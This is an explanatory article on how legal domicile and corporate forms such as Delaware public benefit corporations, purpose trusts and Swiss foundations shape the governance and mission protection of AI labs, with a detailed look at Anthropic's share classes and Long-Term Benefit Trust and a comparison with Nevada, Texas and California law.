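# Choosing the legal domicile of mission-driven AI organisations

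## What does an AI organisation's legal domicile decide?

The legal domicile of a company or charity is the jurisdiction under whose law its founders incorporated it. That law determines how directors take office, what they owe and to whom, and who may sue them. For most businesses the choice is routine. It matters more for an organisation that develops artificial intelligence (AI) under a public mission, such as making the technology safe, because such a promise is worth little unless the law lets somebody enforce it. OpenAI and Anthropic, two leading American developers with such missions, are both domiciled in the state of Delaware, though their main offices are in San Francisco.

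An organisation's domicile can be far from its headquarters, the place from which people run it. The *Swiss Civil Code* (1907) places an entity's seat where its administration happens, unless its articles of association name somewhere else. Tax residence is a separate matter, because each tax authority applies its own test. Under US federal law it is based on the place of incorporation, while Britain also counts a foreign company as resident if its directors exercise central control there, so two countries can claim the same company. A stock listing adds the rules of the exchange, but those of the domicile still apply. Swiss law, for example, gives shareholders of listed companies a binding vote on executive pay, and according to the legal publisher Chambers the requirement covers companies incorporated in Switzerland whether their shares trade at home or abroad. An organisation is also subject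 to the laws of the places where it has staff, computers or customers.

### Two rules for finding a company's law

American courts start from the internal affairs doctrine, under which the law of the state of incorporation governs relations among a corporation, its directors and its shareholders, wherever those people live or work.

The outcome of a contested merger in 2005 depended on the doctrine. Examen, a Delaware company, had agreed to merge with a subsidiary of the publisher Reed Elsevier. VantagePoint, a venture capital firm that owned 83% of Examen's preferred shares, went to court to stop the deal. Under Delaware law and Examen's charter, all shareholders voted together, which left VantagePoint with about 13.5% of the votes. Under Californian law, the preferred shareholders would have voted separately, and VantagePoint could have blocked the merger alone. VantagePoint relied on section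 2115 of California's corporations code, which imposes Californian rules on a company from elsewhere if its property, payroll and sales are on average more than 50% Californian and people with Californian addresses hold more than half of its voting shares.

In *Vantagepoint Venture v. Examen, Inc* (2005), the Delaware Supreme Court held that Delaware law alone governed the shareholder vote. It reasoned that a company can meet California's test one year and fail it the next, and that directors and shareholders need to know in advance which standards bind them. The court also based the internal affairs doctrine on the US Constitution, but said the doctrine does not cover outsiders' rights, such as claims in contract or for injury.

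California's courts may not agree. An appeal court there applied section 2115 to a Utah company in 1982, but another panel questioned that ruling in 2003. In JD Supra's *The Internal Affairs Doctrine*, a lawyer doubted that Californian judges would follow Delaware's. This uncertainty matters in practice for a lab with its staff and many of its shareholders in San Francisco.

Much of continental Europe originally took the opposite approach. Under the real seat rule, a company is governed by the law of the place where it is actually managed, wherever it is registered. Von Hein explains in *Company Law (International)* (2012) that the rule aims to protect outsiders, because founders could otherwise escape a country's protections for creditors and employees by registering abroad. Germany, France and Italy traditionally followed the rule, while Switzerland, Denmark and the Netherlands did not.

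European Union law has since narrowed the rule. In 1992 a Danish couple formed Centros Ltd in England, with £100 of capital that nobody paid in and a registered office at a friend's home. The company never traded. When the couple applied to open a Danish branch that would run its entire business, the Danish authorities refused because the arrangement avoided Denmark's minimum capital requirement of 200,000 kroner. The European Court of Justice ruled against Denmark in *Centros Ltd v Erhvervs* (1999). It held that choosing the member state with the least restrictive company law is not in itself an abuse, though a state may still act against proven fraud.

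Germany, unlike Denmark, was a real seat country, and the European Court of Justice ruled on a German case three years later. Überseering, a Dutch company, owned a garage and a motel in Düsseldorf and wanted to sue a contractor over defective paintwork. Two Germans had bought all its shares, and the German courts held that it had moved its management to Germany and could not sue unless it reincorporated there. Under the European court's ruling in *Case C-208/00* (2002), an EU state must accept a company from another member state in the legal form its founders chose.

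That protection extends to the wider European Economic Area (the EU with Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway), but not to Switzerland. In *II ZR 158/06* (2008), the BGH, Germany's highest civil court, considered a Swiss company whose opponent in a lease dispute said it was managed from Germany. Assuming this was true, the court treated the company as a German partnership, which could sue but whose owners were personally liable for its debts without limit. PwC's *Does a letterbox company have legal capacity?* explains that a company with only one owner cannot be classed as a partnership. Von Hein reports that a German-American treaty of friendship secures recognition for an American corporation run from Germany. On this one point, a lab that might someday move its management to Berlin is safer with a Delaware registration than with a Swiss one.

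### Who owns each legal form, and who can hold it to its purpose

Domicile also fixes the menu of legal forms. Four of them recur among mission-driven AI organisations.

A charitable non-profit has no owners. Its assets must serve a public purpose and cannot be distributed as profit. In the United States, the main outside enforcer is the state attorney general, who can sue to protect charitable assets. Philanthropy Roundtable, a donors' association, warns in *Where should you incorporate your foundation?* that the board of a Delaware non-profit can generally change even the organisation's ultimate mission unless the certificate of incorporation forbids it. Founders can forbid such changes there, or require the consent of 80% of the board or of a named outsider.

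A public benefit corporation (PBC) is owned by shareholders, who may receive dividends and sell their shares as in any other company. Its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people the company affects and a stated public benefit. In Delaware, only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue over how directors do this, so the public that is supposed to benefit cannot. Anthropic is a PBC, and OpenAI's business arm has been one since the 2025 restructuring.

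In a purpose trust, trustees hold property for a stated aim instead of for named people. The trustees legally own the property but may not use it for themselves. Because there is no beneficiary to complain, the trust deed usually names someone to enforce the purpose, and a court can intervene if that person fails to do so. Anthropic uses such a trust to hold a special class of shares that carries the right to elect directors.

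In civil-law countries such as Switzerland, a foundation is a legal person formed from assets that a founder has dedicated to a purpose. It has no shareholders or members. Article 84 of the Swiss Civil Code requires a state authority to ensure that the assets go to their declared purpose. In the United States, "foundation" is often only part of an organisation's name. The OpenAI Foundation, for example, is a Delaware non-profit corporation.

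### An invented lab in Zurich

Suppose some founders set up an AI lab as a Swiss company limited by shares. A Swiss foundation with the mission in its charter owns 60% of the company, and investors of various nationalities own the rest. The foundation's board meets in Zurich, but little else happens there. The lab's managers and researchers work in San Francisco, it trains its models on rented computers in American data centres, and its customers are in the EU.

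If the investors sue the directors over a merger, Swiss law governs the dispute. Under Article 154 of Switzerland's *Federal Act on Private International Law*, a company is subject to the law under which it is organised. Article 155 applies that law to the company's organisation, its internal relationships and liability for breaches of company law. The act counts any "organised unit of assets" as a company, so the same rule covers the foundation.

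An American judge would probably reach the same result. FanDuel, a betting company, was incorporated in Scotland and run from New York, where its directors approved a merger that left the ordinary shareholders with nothing. Those shareholders sued under New York law, but in 2024 the state's highest court applied Scots law. *Court of Appeals Bolsters the Internal Affairs Doctrine* (New York Business Divorce, 2024) explains that anyone who wants New York law in such a case must now prove both that the company has virtually no contact with its place of incorporation beyond being registered there and that New York has a dominant interest in the matter. The Zurich lab comes uncomfortably close to meeting the first condition, and the foundation's meetings where the lab is incorporated may be its best evidence against it.

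A Californian court would not be bound by New York's test and might look to section 2115. If nearly all of the lab's payroll and property but almost none of its sales are in California, the average of the three percentages is about two thirds, above the section's 50% threshold. The section would still not apply, but only because a shareholder in Zurich holds most of the votes. If the foundation sold enough of its stake to become a minority holder and the buyers lived in California, the investors could argue for Californian law.

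Safety rules work differently because they bind the lab as a developer or seller rather than governing relations inside the company. The EU's AI Act applies to anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the provider is based. California's 2025 frontier AI statute, SB 53, covers developers based on how much computing they use in training. Neither law exempts a lab registered in Switzerland. If someone harmed by the lab's model sued in Switzerland, the court would also consider the safety rules in force where the lab had acted, under Article 142 of Switzerland's Private International Law Act.

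If the US government orders the lab to stop sending its model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model) to a certain country, American export law applies because the lab's staff, computers and weights are all in the United States.

The lab owes tax in several places. Switzerland treats it as a tax resident because its registered seat is there. The United States taxes the profits of its San Francisco office, and a treaty between the two countries limits double taxation. Sales to customers in the EU are generally subject to value added tax there.

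A former member of the foundation's board then complains that the foundation is using its 60% stake to push the lab towards profit at the expense of safety. Swiss law governs again, and the complaint goes to the Swiss supervisory authority. Article 84 lists who may complain: beneficiaries, creditors, the founder, donors, and current and former board members, provided they have an interest in the foundation's proper administration. The list does not include a worried researcher in San Francisco or a member of the public. The supervisor's remedies range from a reminder to the removal of board members, but Jakob (2024), a law professor at the University of Zurich, describes the supervision as purely legal and respectful of the board's discretion. A complainant would therefore have to show that the board had broken the law or the charter, and poor judgement about safety might not be enough.

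Even a judge in Zurich would apply foreign law to much of the lab's daily business. By default, the Swiss act subjects an employment contract to the law of the place where the employee habitually works, and agreements about an employee's inventions follow the employment contract. Californian law would therefore decide who owns the code of a researcher who works in California, unless the contract validly chose another law. A consumer whom the lab targeted with advertising in their home country keeps the protection of that country's law, and the lab cannot contract out of it. The law of the affected market applies to restraints of competition.

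Founders weigh two main considerations when choosing a domicile. The first is distance from powerful states. Founders hope that a home outside the United States and China will make it harder for either government to commandeer the organisation or change its mission. The second is the quality of corporate law, meaning how predictable the rules are, how expert the judges are, and how firmly founders can write a purpose into the governing documents. *Where to incorporate*, by the law firm WilmerHale, recommends Delaware to founders who plan to raise outside money, because a specialist court there has published many decisions and investors already know the rules. Either consideration can matter only for questions that domicile controls.

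| Follows | Matter | Law that applies to the Zurich lab |
|---|---|---|
| Domicile | Directors' duties, board powers, shareholder votes | Swiss, with some risk of a Californian claim; German if managers ran the lab from Germany |
| Domicile | Enforcement of the foundation's purpose | Swiss, through the supervisory authority |
| Domicile | Shareholder votes on pay after a stock listing | Swiss, even if the shares trade in New York |
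| Domicile and operations | Tax on profits | Swiss as the state of residence; American on the San Francisco office's profits |
| Operations | Employment contracts and employees' inventions | Californian by default |
| Operations | Export controls on chips and model weights | American |
| Operations | Safety duties tied to training large models | Californian |
| Markets | Safety duties tied to selling models | EU |
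| Markets | Consumer contracts, competition, value added tax | Mostly EU and national law where the customers are |
| Markets | Disclosure to investors after a stock listing | The law of the country where the shares trade |

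## What does Delaware law let a company do to protect its mission?

Directors of an ordinary Delaware company may pursue a mission alongside profit, but if a shareholder objects in court, they have to defend the mission as good for shareholders in the long run. For founders who want more than that, Delaware has offered the public benefit corporation (PBC) since August 1, 2013, according to Practical Law (2020), a legal reference service. The special rules for PBCs are in eight short sections of the state's corporation law, numbered 361 to 368. Otherwise, a PBC follows the same law as other Delaware companies.

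### The public benefit corporation statute

Founders create a PBC by naming at least one specific public benefit in the certificate of incorporation, usually called the charter. The Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* defines a public benefit as a positive effect, or a reduction in negative effects, on any group or interest other than the shareholders as such, so almost any purpose qualifies. Anthropic's stated benefit is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly, for humanity's long-term benefit. Directors could cite this broad purpose to justify either releasing a powerful model or withholding it.

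Section 365 requires directors to balance the interests of shareholders, the interests of affected people and the stated benefit, but it does not rank the three. A director meets this duty if the decision is informed and free of conflicts of interest, and is not one that "no person of ordinary, sound judgment would approve".

The statute gives directors nearly as much protection when they don't put safety first as when they do. Suppose a board has to decide whether to release a model that the company's safety staff consider risky. If the directors read and discuss the staff's report, then release the model anyway because a rival is about to launch a similar one, a shareholder who sues over the mission will very probably lose. If the board instead holds the model back for a year and gives up billions in revenue, an investor who sues over the lost profit faces the same test and will probably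 lose too.

Owning shares does not by itself count as a conflict of interest when a director strikes this balance. This matters at Anthropic, whose co-founders, two of whom sit on the board, each own about 240 million shares (Lichtenberg, 2026, *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk*). Each holding was worth about $21 billion at the closing price of $88.91 on November 20, 2026 (Zinner, 2026, *Anthropic After the IPO*).

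Directors also face little risk of paying damages, though a court could still block their decisions. Delaware lets a charter excuse directors from damages for carelessness, but not for bad faith or disloyalty. Unless the charter says otherwise, section 365 does not treat a director's failure to balance the three interests as bad faith or disloyalty if the director has no conflict of interest.

The stake shareholders need to sue over the balance depends on whether the company is listed. In a private company, the shareholders who sue must together own at least 2% of the shares. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough if that is less than 2%. Shortly before Anthropic went public, a Reuters report, carried by KSL as *Who controls powerful AI?*, put its expected valuation at $1.5 trillion, 2% of which is $30 billion. After the listing, about 22,500 shares at the November 20 price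 would be enough, so far more shareholders can bring a case, though it is no easier to win.

Every two years, a PBC must report to its shareholders on its objectives for the public benefit, the standards by which it measures progress, and the results. The board chooses those standards, and the company does not have to publish the report.

### The vote needed to abandon the form

Until 2020, a PBC needed the approval of two thirds of its outstanding voting shares to delete its public benefit from the charter or to merge into a company without one. The original Delaware act also made it hard to become a PBC. It gave appraisal rights to shareholders who opposed the conversion, which let them have a court value their shares and make the company buy them out.

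The legislature then removed both rules. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2017), section 363 still covered the votes and appraisal rights for such changes. In the Delaware Code's *Public Benefit Corporations* (2020), section 363 only stops non-profit corporations from merging with PBCs. The ordinary rule for charter amendments now applies, so the board proposes the change and holders of a majority of the voting power approve it. Unless its founders have added protections beyond those in the statute, a PBC can therefore drop its mission as easily as it can make most other changes to its charter.

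### What founders can add

Founders can write the old voting threshold, or a higher one, into the charter. If the charter requires 80% of the votes to change the company's purpose, Delaware law also requires 80% to remove that requirement. The charter can also require the company to publish its public benefit report every year and to be certified by an outside body. It can treat a failure to balance the three interests as disloyalty, which would expose directors to damages.

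Special classes of shares go further because they can give voting power to holders who have invested almost nothing. A charter can create a class that elects some or all of the directors, or that can veto certain decisions. An amendment that would harm the class's special rights generally needs the class's approval, so a single share can carry a right that all the other shareholders together cannot remove by amending the charter.

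Somebody has to own that share, however, and a person may die, sell it or change their mind. A trust avoids this problem, but trust law traditionally required either a charitable purpose or identifiable beneficiaries who could go to court. Charitable status would bring supervision by the attorney general, and it fits badly with a body that must also consider investors' profits. Section 3556 of Delaware's laws on estates allows a non-charitable purpose trust as long as the purpose is not impossible to achieve, and a court can appoint an enforcer if the trust deed names none. Delaware sets no time limit on enforcing such a trust, whereas the Uniform Trust Code, a model law that most American states have adopted in some form, would normally stop enforcement after 21 years.

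Anthropic's trust is a Delaware purpose trust. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, a sceptical post on the Effective Altruism Forum, quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company can enforce it, as can groups of shareholders who have held enough of the company for long enough. This is an odd choice of enforcers, because the trustees are supposed to keep these parties' commercial interests in check. If the trustees neglected the mission in the company's favour, a member of the public would have no obvious way to object.

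### What the Court of Chancery contributes

Disputes over all these devices go to the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist court for company law and trusts, so the same court can rule on both a company's charter and the Delaware trust that holds its special shares. Its judges decide cases without juries, explain their decisions in detailed written opinions and can hear an urgent case within weeks. Appeals go directly to the Delaware Supreme Court.

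The court's decisions help most with drafting. In 1989 it held that a clause giving preferred shareholders a separate vote on harmful charter amendments did not cover a merger with the same effect. Nine years later the Delaware Supreme Court enforced a clause in another company's charter that protected preferred shareholders from harmful changes "whether by merger, consolidation or otherwise". If a founder leaves out those words, a buyer may be able to remove the mission lock by merging the company into a shell.

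The best-known ruling on protecting a company's mission involves Craigslist, a classified advertising website organised as an ordinary corporation. The people who controlled it ran it partly as a community service. They adopted a takeover defence against eBay, which owned about 28% of the company, and said it would protect Craigslist's culture after their deaths. In 2010 the court struck the defence down because directors of a for-profit corporation must promote its value for the shareholders. The PBC, created three years later, relieves directors of that difficulty. But courts have decided far fewer cases about its balancing duty than about share classes or conflicts of interest, so a founder can predict fairly well how the court would read a voting clause, but much less well what it would expect of a board that has promised to benefit humanity.

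### Anthropic's five classes of shares

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed on October 26 before selling shares to the public, shows how far founders can take these tools. It describes five classes of common stock.

| Class | Who holds it | Votes | Claim on profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Public investors, the co-founders and other shareholders | One per share, but never more than 49.9% of the general vote in total | Yes |
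| N | Mainly business partners such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires a vote | Same as Class A |
| F | A company owned by the seven co-founders (one share) | 50.1% of the general vote | None |
| T | The Long-Term Benefit Trust (one share) | Elects and removes a majority of the board | None |
| E | Employees other than the co-founders | Only on certain limited matters | None |

The powers of Class F and Class T do not overlap. The founders' single Class F share decides the general vote, which covers shareholder proposals and the election of three of the seven directors. Issuing more Class A stock cannot dilute that share. The trust, through Class T, elects the other four directors, although Zinner reports from the final prospectus that one of those four seats needs an additional approval. People who bought shares in the public offering get a share of the profits but have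 almost no say in these decisions.

The founders vote their share as a group. If a majority of them cannot agree, Lichtenberg explains, their share is split in the same proportions as the Class A votes, so public investors have real influence only when the founders are divided. Class F ends once fewer than three of the seven founders have remained in the founders' company for 90 days. The board then divides into three groups of similar size, each elected for three years, which would slow any attempt to replace it. Class T has no expiry date, so the trust's relative power should grow as the founders leave.

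Class N stock denies votes to Anthropic's largest commercial partners. After the offering, Amazon held 14.6% of the company and Google 13.4%, not counting the extra shares the banks could sell. A Class N share generally becomes a voting Class A share if its owner sells it to an unaffiliated buyer.

*Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) describes Class E as a vote on specified protections. Employees cannot use it to choose directors or set company policy, but it can matter when someone tries to change the company's structure.

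The trust has five seats, one of which was empty at the time of the offering. The trustees appoint their own successors by majority vote, for one-year terms that they can renew without limit. They must tell the board's nominating and governance committee about an appointment in advance. Because the trust controls the board, Nasdaq's rules don't require this committee to be independent, and it includes Anthropic's president and co-founder, Daniela Amodei. The advance notice gives management a chance to object before a trustee takes office, but no power to veto the appointment.

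Formal control of the board has not always given Anthropic's trust a working majority. The business ethicist Ewan Kingston recounts that Anthropic announced on April 14, 2026 that directors appointed by the trust had become a majority. One of them resigned in May. In early October, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, listed three trust appointees among six sitting directors, with the trust's fourth seat still empty. Under the charter then in force, the chief executive could normally break a tie. The trust therefore went months without the majority it was entitled to because nobody had filled the seat.

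### Who can override the trust?

John Morley and other advisers who helped design the trust described its amendment rules in *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, 2023). A supermajority of shareholders could change the trust and its powers without the trustees' agreement. The designers called this a failsafe against the trustees' actions, and the required supermajority was to grow over time. Neither they nor Anthropic published the percentage then. Fortune (June 2026) reported on a law paper that described Anthropic's model as better than OpenAI's but also pointed out the investors' power to end the trust.

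In the charter that Anthropic adopted in September 2026, loops found nothing that let shareholders override the trust. Converting the Class T share into an ordinary share required the trust's consent and supermajorities of several other classes. The override was probably in the trust agreement, which Anthropic had not published, though loops only presumes this. If so, the charter protected the share, but the agreement let shareholders change or dissolve the trust that held it. Anyone who read only the charter would then have thought the mission lock stronger than it was.

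The public offering changed who can use the override. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes from the registration statement that the founders and employees can together overrule the trust. If so, an override that once protected investors from the trustees is now largely a power of insiders. How much protection remains depends on how large an employee vote the override requires. A bare majority would be fairly easy to win at a company where the founders lead the staff and influence their pay. A requirement of 80% or more might limit the override to emergencies in which nearly everyone believed the trustees had gone wrong.

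Under Delaware's default rule, the board would have to propose dropping PBC status, and the trust's appointees normally form the board's majority. The founders' 50.1% would then be enough to approve the change. The trust and the founders would therefore need each other's support, but together they could make the change without public shareholders' consent, unless the charter required a further vote. If the trust lost its special share to someone with no commitment to the mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's public benefit provisions, according to the Reuters report. Those provisions would then be only as strong as the lenient test in section 365.

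### Do outside stewards have real power?

In *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups* (2026), Gad Weiss, a fellow at New York University's law school, doubts that arrangements like this one protect the public. Weiss calls the disinterested outsiders who hold control "alignment stewards" and sets two conditions for recommending the model. It must change decisions that the company would otherwise have got wrong, and it must not make raising money or hiring talent so difficult that society loses more than it gains. Weiss finds that the best-known versions struggle to meet either condition.

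The central objection is that votes are only one source of control. An AI company also needs money, computing power and expertise, and the people who supply them have influence even without a board seat. Even stewards who care only about the public may give way if they expect the company to collapse otherwise. Weiss is similarly sceptical of the profit caps OpenAI once used, because a large technology company may invest to get early access to a product or to sell computing services, and a cap on its dividends does not limit those gains.

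Anthropic's finances show why this is a serious worry. By Zinner's account, the company has commitments of roughly $900 billion over many years, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Several suppliers are also shareholders, and their contracts determine when Anthropic can draw on financing and what happens if it misses a rent payment. Denying these suppliers votes does not remove the leverage their contracts give them. Zinner points out, however, that having these rights does not prove that any supplier has used them to pressure Anthropic.

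Weiss also distinguishes conflicts of interest from competence. A steward with no shares may be impartial but know too little to recognise a dangerous decision, while the founders who understand the technology best have the most money at stake. At the time of the offering, the four trustees were the head of a global health organisation, the head of a national security think tank, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve and a physicist. Mowshowitz likewise considers the trustees suited to good governance rather than to AI safety. Their limited role partly answers this concern, because they do not have to judge models themselves. According to Popular AI's reading of the registration statement, they have no authority over daily management and strategy, so their main task is to choose directors who can judge models. But the directors known to be the trust's choices in October came from Netflix,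 the drug company Novartis and the first Trump White House, so much of Weiss's concern remains.

Another argument is that the special legal form adds little. Directors of an ordinary Delaware company can already spend money on safety if they can plausibly say it will benefit shareholders in the long term, and courts rarely second-guess them. Investors can also promise in advance not to sue. Weiss adds that such lawsuits are rare among start-ups because a reputation for suing founders is bad for an investor's business.

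The Craigslist case shows the limit of this argument. Craigslist's directors lost because they did not persuade the court that protecting the site's culture served shareholders. Most safety spending is easy to defend in those terms, since a disaster would be expensive for the company too. It is harder to defend giving up a large and fairly certain profit mainly to benefit outsiders, such as by permanently shelving a successful model. A PBC's directors can give that benefit as their reason, while an ordinary company's directors would have to argue that the decision served future profits. Founders adopt a mission lock for such decisions, even though they may be rare.

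The designers of Anthropic's trust wrote before Weiss, so their case only partly answers this critique. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the trust was meant to give directors the right accountability and incentives at key moments when the company's decisions could have effects far beyond it. Trustees have no financial interest in the company, so they can support a director who votes for a costly delay. On the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, the designers called the trust a "modest experiment" and defended the shareholder override as a safeguard while everyone gained experience with it. They planned to make the override harder to use as the technology became more powerful.

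Weiss's own account of directors' freedom partly supports the designers, because if courts will accept almost any informed and honest decision, the legal duty matters less than who appoints the directors. A trust that can replace four of seven directors has a power that no wording of the balancing duty could provide. The designers have no equally good answer on informal leverage. The trustees can replace directors, but they cannot supply chips or money, and a new board would depend on the same suppliers. Weiss's worry that unusual structures scare off investors looks weaker after Anthropic's record share sale, though a less sought-after company might not get such terms.

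### How much of this depends on Delaware?

Most of Anthropic's protection comes from documents that its lawyers could have written for a company in another American state. Special classes of shares, founder control, supermajority clauses and benefit corporations are all common in American company law. The model benefit corporation law that many other states have followed is stricter by default than Delaware's, because it requires an annual public report assessing the company against an outside standard and a two-thirds vote to stop being a benefit corporation. A Delaware company can match these terms only if its founders put them in the charter.

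The purpose trust depends more on Delaware, because many states limit how long such a trust can last. But the trust and the company can be in different states. A Delaware trust could hold a special share in a Nevada or Texas company, so founders could move the company to either state and leave the trust in Delaware. The law of the company's new state would govern what the share could do, while Delaware law would still govern the trustees' duties.

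The Court of Chancery is the part of Delaware's system that founders cannot reproduce in another state. Other states have business courts, and their judges can read Delaware's opinions, but they don't have to follow those opinions when interpreting their own statutes. This matters most for unusual arrangements like Anthropic's. Courts have little experience with its classes F, T and E, and the outcome of a dispute over them would depend on how a judge reads a few clauses in a charter and a trust agreement.

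## Do Nevada, Texas or California offer a better home than Delaware?

The Court of Chancery is Delaware's main attraction for many companies, but its rulings have driven some technology companies away. In January 2024 it cancelled Elon Musk's pay package of about $56 billion, which Tesla's shareholders had approved. Tesla moved its domicile to Texas that June. In February 2024 the court let Tripadvisor's shareholders challenge a planned move to Nevada because the move would make the people in control of the company harder to sue. The Delaware Supreme Court later reversed both rulings, but both companies have left Delaware.

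### Why Andreessen Horowitz moved to Nevada

The venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz moved its main business from Delaware to Nevada in July 2025 and encouraged start-ups to consider doing the same. *We're Leaving Delaware, And We Think You Should Consider Leaving Too* (Ramaswamy, Hill and McKinley, 2025) accused the Court of Chancery of subjective rulings and apparent bias against technology founders. Its main legal complaint was about the business judgment rule, the presumption that directors act honestly and on good information. Delaware's judges created that rule and can cut it back, whereas Nevada's legislature wrote it into statute.

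They also praised Nevada for making directors pay damages only for serious wrongdoing, and for letting only shareholders with at least 15% of the shares inspect a company's books. They wrote that some of the firm's partners were reconsidering whether to sit on the boards of Delaware companies at all. The advantages they cited all protect directors and founders from shareholders but don't help anyone hold a company to a promise.

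Few start-ups had followed the first companies out of Delaware by April 2025, according to the law firm Orrick's *UK Founder Series* (2025). Most of the companies that left were large and listed, or had a dominant shareholder who wanted to go. Orrick advised founders to wait unless they had an urgent reason to leave, because lawyers and investors know Delaware's rules, while other states are still developing theirs.

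### Delaware's response

Delaware enacted Senate Bill 21 (SB 21) on March 25, 2025. Cooley's *Delaware Supreme Court Rejects Constitutional Challenges to DGCL Safe Harbor Amendments* (2026) says it is widely viewed as an effort to win back companies considering a move. Its main provisions cover deals between a company and a shareholder who controls it. Before SB 21, a board that wanted judges to defer to such a deal needed the approval of both an independent committee and a majority of the other shareholders. Troutman Pepper Locke's *Delaware Supreme Court Upholds Constitutionality of SB 21* explains that either is now enough, unless the controller is taking the company private. A court can't block a deal with the required approval or award damages over it.

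Thomas Rutledge, a shareholder in the power company Clearway Energy, soon challenged the law. He had sued over a $117 million purchase of assets from Clearway's controlling shareholder. Mondaq's *SB 21 Survives* reports that he argued the legislature had unlawfully curtailed the Court of Chancery's powers and wiped out claims shareholders already held. On February 27, 2026, the Delaware Supreme Court unanimously rejected both arguments. It held that the Court of Chancery still has jurisdiction over these cases and that the legislature may change the standards that court applies. Potter Anderson, the law firm that represented the state, acknowledges that the bill's supporters also wanted to protect the revenue Delaware earns from companies.

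SB 21 left the duties of PBC directors unchanged, but it matters to an AI lab whose founders control the vote and also own one of its suppliers. If the lab bought a data centre from a founder's other company, approval by a properly informed independent committee would now usually protect the deal. SB 21 also shows how quickly Delaware will rewrite its company law, even for past deals, when companies threaten to leave. Founders who want a mission to last for decades should put its protections in the charter instead of relying on the state's default rules.

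### Four sets of rules

Texas is openly competing for Delaware's business. The Senate Research Center's *Bill Analysis* (2025) presents the state's reform, SB 29, as a step towards making Texas "the corporate law capital of America". Nevada has worked to keep Delaware's case law out. The Nevada Legislature's *SB203 R1*, a 2017 bill, declares that other states' laws and court decisions must not modify the duties of a Nevada director.

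| | Delaware | Nevada | Texas | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| When directors owe damages | Charter may excuse carelessness, but not disloyalty, bad faith or knowing illegality | Only for intentional misconduct, fraud or knowing illegality, unless the charter is stricter | In listed companies and those that opt in, only for fraud, intentional misconduct, knowing illegality or acts beyond the company's powers | Charter may excuse carelessness, but not recklessness, sustained inattention or self-dealing |
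| Who may sue for an ordinary company | Anyone who held shares at the time of the wrong | Same as Delaware | Same, but many larger companies may require a stake of up to 3% | Generally the same; a court may demand security of up to $50,000 |
| Access to records | Any shareholder with a proper purpose; mainly formal records | Financial books open to holders of 15% | Holders of 5%, or of any stake for six months; most emails excluded | Any shareholder with a related purpose; accounts and minutes |
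| Vote to stop being a benefit company | Majority of the voting power | Two thirds of every class | Two thirds of the voting shares | Two thirds of every class |
| Benefit report | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to the public | Every two years, to shareholders | Every year, to the public |
| Who may enforce the benefit duties | Holders of 2%, or of $2 million in shares if listed | Holders of 2% of any class, a director, 5% owners of a parent company, anyone the charter names | Same as Delaware | Any shareholder, a director, 5% owners of a parent company, anyone the charter names |
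| Specialist court | Court of Chancery: appointed judges, no juries | Business courts: elected judges, juries unless waived | Business Court since 2024: appointed judges, juries unless waived | No statewide business court; some counties have judges for complex cases |

At a company worth $1.5 trillion, the value Reuters expected for Anthropic shortly before its listing, the 3% threshold in Texas would come to $45 billion of shares, more than twice the holding of any Anthropic co-founder. The Texas *Business Organizations Code* sets a lower threshold for suits over a PBC's duty to balance profit and public benefit, and gives the PBC rules priority where the two conflict. A Texas court would still have to decide whether directors of a listed PBC can also rely on the newer protection against damages.

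Under the Texas Legislature's *S.B. No. 29* (2025), a shareholder can inspect emails and text messages only if they put a company's action into effect, which could matter a great deal in a dispute about safety. A shareholder could normally inspect the minutes of the board meeting that approved a model's release, but not an engineer's emailed warning about the model. Smith (2025), in *Rule 202*, suggests that shareholders might get around this limit by using a Texas procedure for seeking evidence before a lawsuit begins.

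Texas, however, makes it harder than Delaware does for a company to abandon its mission. It kept the two-thirds vote requirement and dissenting shareholders' right to be bought out, both of which Delaware repealed in 2020. It also forbids non-profit corporations from converting into PBCs.

Specialist judges in the newer courts have less independence than Delaware's. The governor of Texas appoints Business Court judges for only two years, compared with 12 in Delaware. Nevada voters elect theirs, but a proposed constitutional amendment would let the governor appoint them. The legislature must pass the amendment again in 2027 before voters can decide on it.

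### Whom does a liability shield protect?

Suppose an investor sues a lab's directors for billions in lost profit because they held back a finished model after worrying safety tests.

An investor who sues the directors of an AI lab will probably lose if the lab is a Delaware public benefit corporation (PBC), because section 365's test is lenient. Directors of a Nevada company are better protected, even if it is an ordinary corporation. Nevada law allows them to consider the interests of "the community or of society", and the investor would have to prove intentional misconduct, fraud or a knowing violation of law. Directors of a listed Texas company have similar protection, and the investor might not own enough shares to sue.

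California makes it easiest for the investor to bring a case to court, but its judges also defer to honest and informed decisions. The directors would therefore probably win in all four states. Nevada and Texas mainly reduce the risk of a long lawsuit, which might reassure an outside director asked to vote for an expensive delay.

Suppose the lab has promised not to release a model until outside experts have tested it, and the directors drop that promise to keep up with a rival. In an ordinary Nevada company, the same shield covers them. Nevada's statute lets directors consider society's interests but doesn't require them to, and this permission gives nobody a right to sue. In a Delaware or Texas PBC, a shareholder with a large enough stake could sue over the balance the directors struck, but would face the same lenient test as the investor who wanted more profit.

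A liability shield thus protects whoever controls the board. That helps the mission only while people committed to it hold that control.

Investors who have lost billions are probably more likely to sue than shareholders who care about a broken promise, so the shield may still favour safety on the whole. But the extra protection adds little, because a Delaware PBC's directors already have strong defences against such investors. The shield also covers conflicts of interest, where shareholders' lawsuits do more good. In Nevada, a court cannot cancel a deal solely because a director has a stake in it if holders of a majority of the voting power knew of the conflict and approved the deal in good faith. The conflicted director's own votes count towards that majority, whereas Delaware's reform counts only the votes of shareholders without such a conflict.

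A promise is easier to enforce if the founders write it into the charter as a limit on what the company may do. Nevada lets a shareholder or the state ask a court to stop business that the charter does not authorise, provided outsiders have not already acquired rights through that business. Delaware and California have similar rules, and in Texas the shield does not cover acts beyond the company's powers. A sufficiently precise charter ban on releasing untested models might qualify as such a limit, but a safety policy on the lab's website would not.

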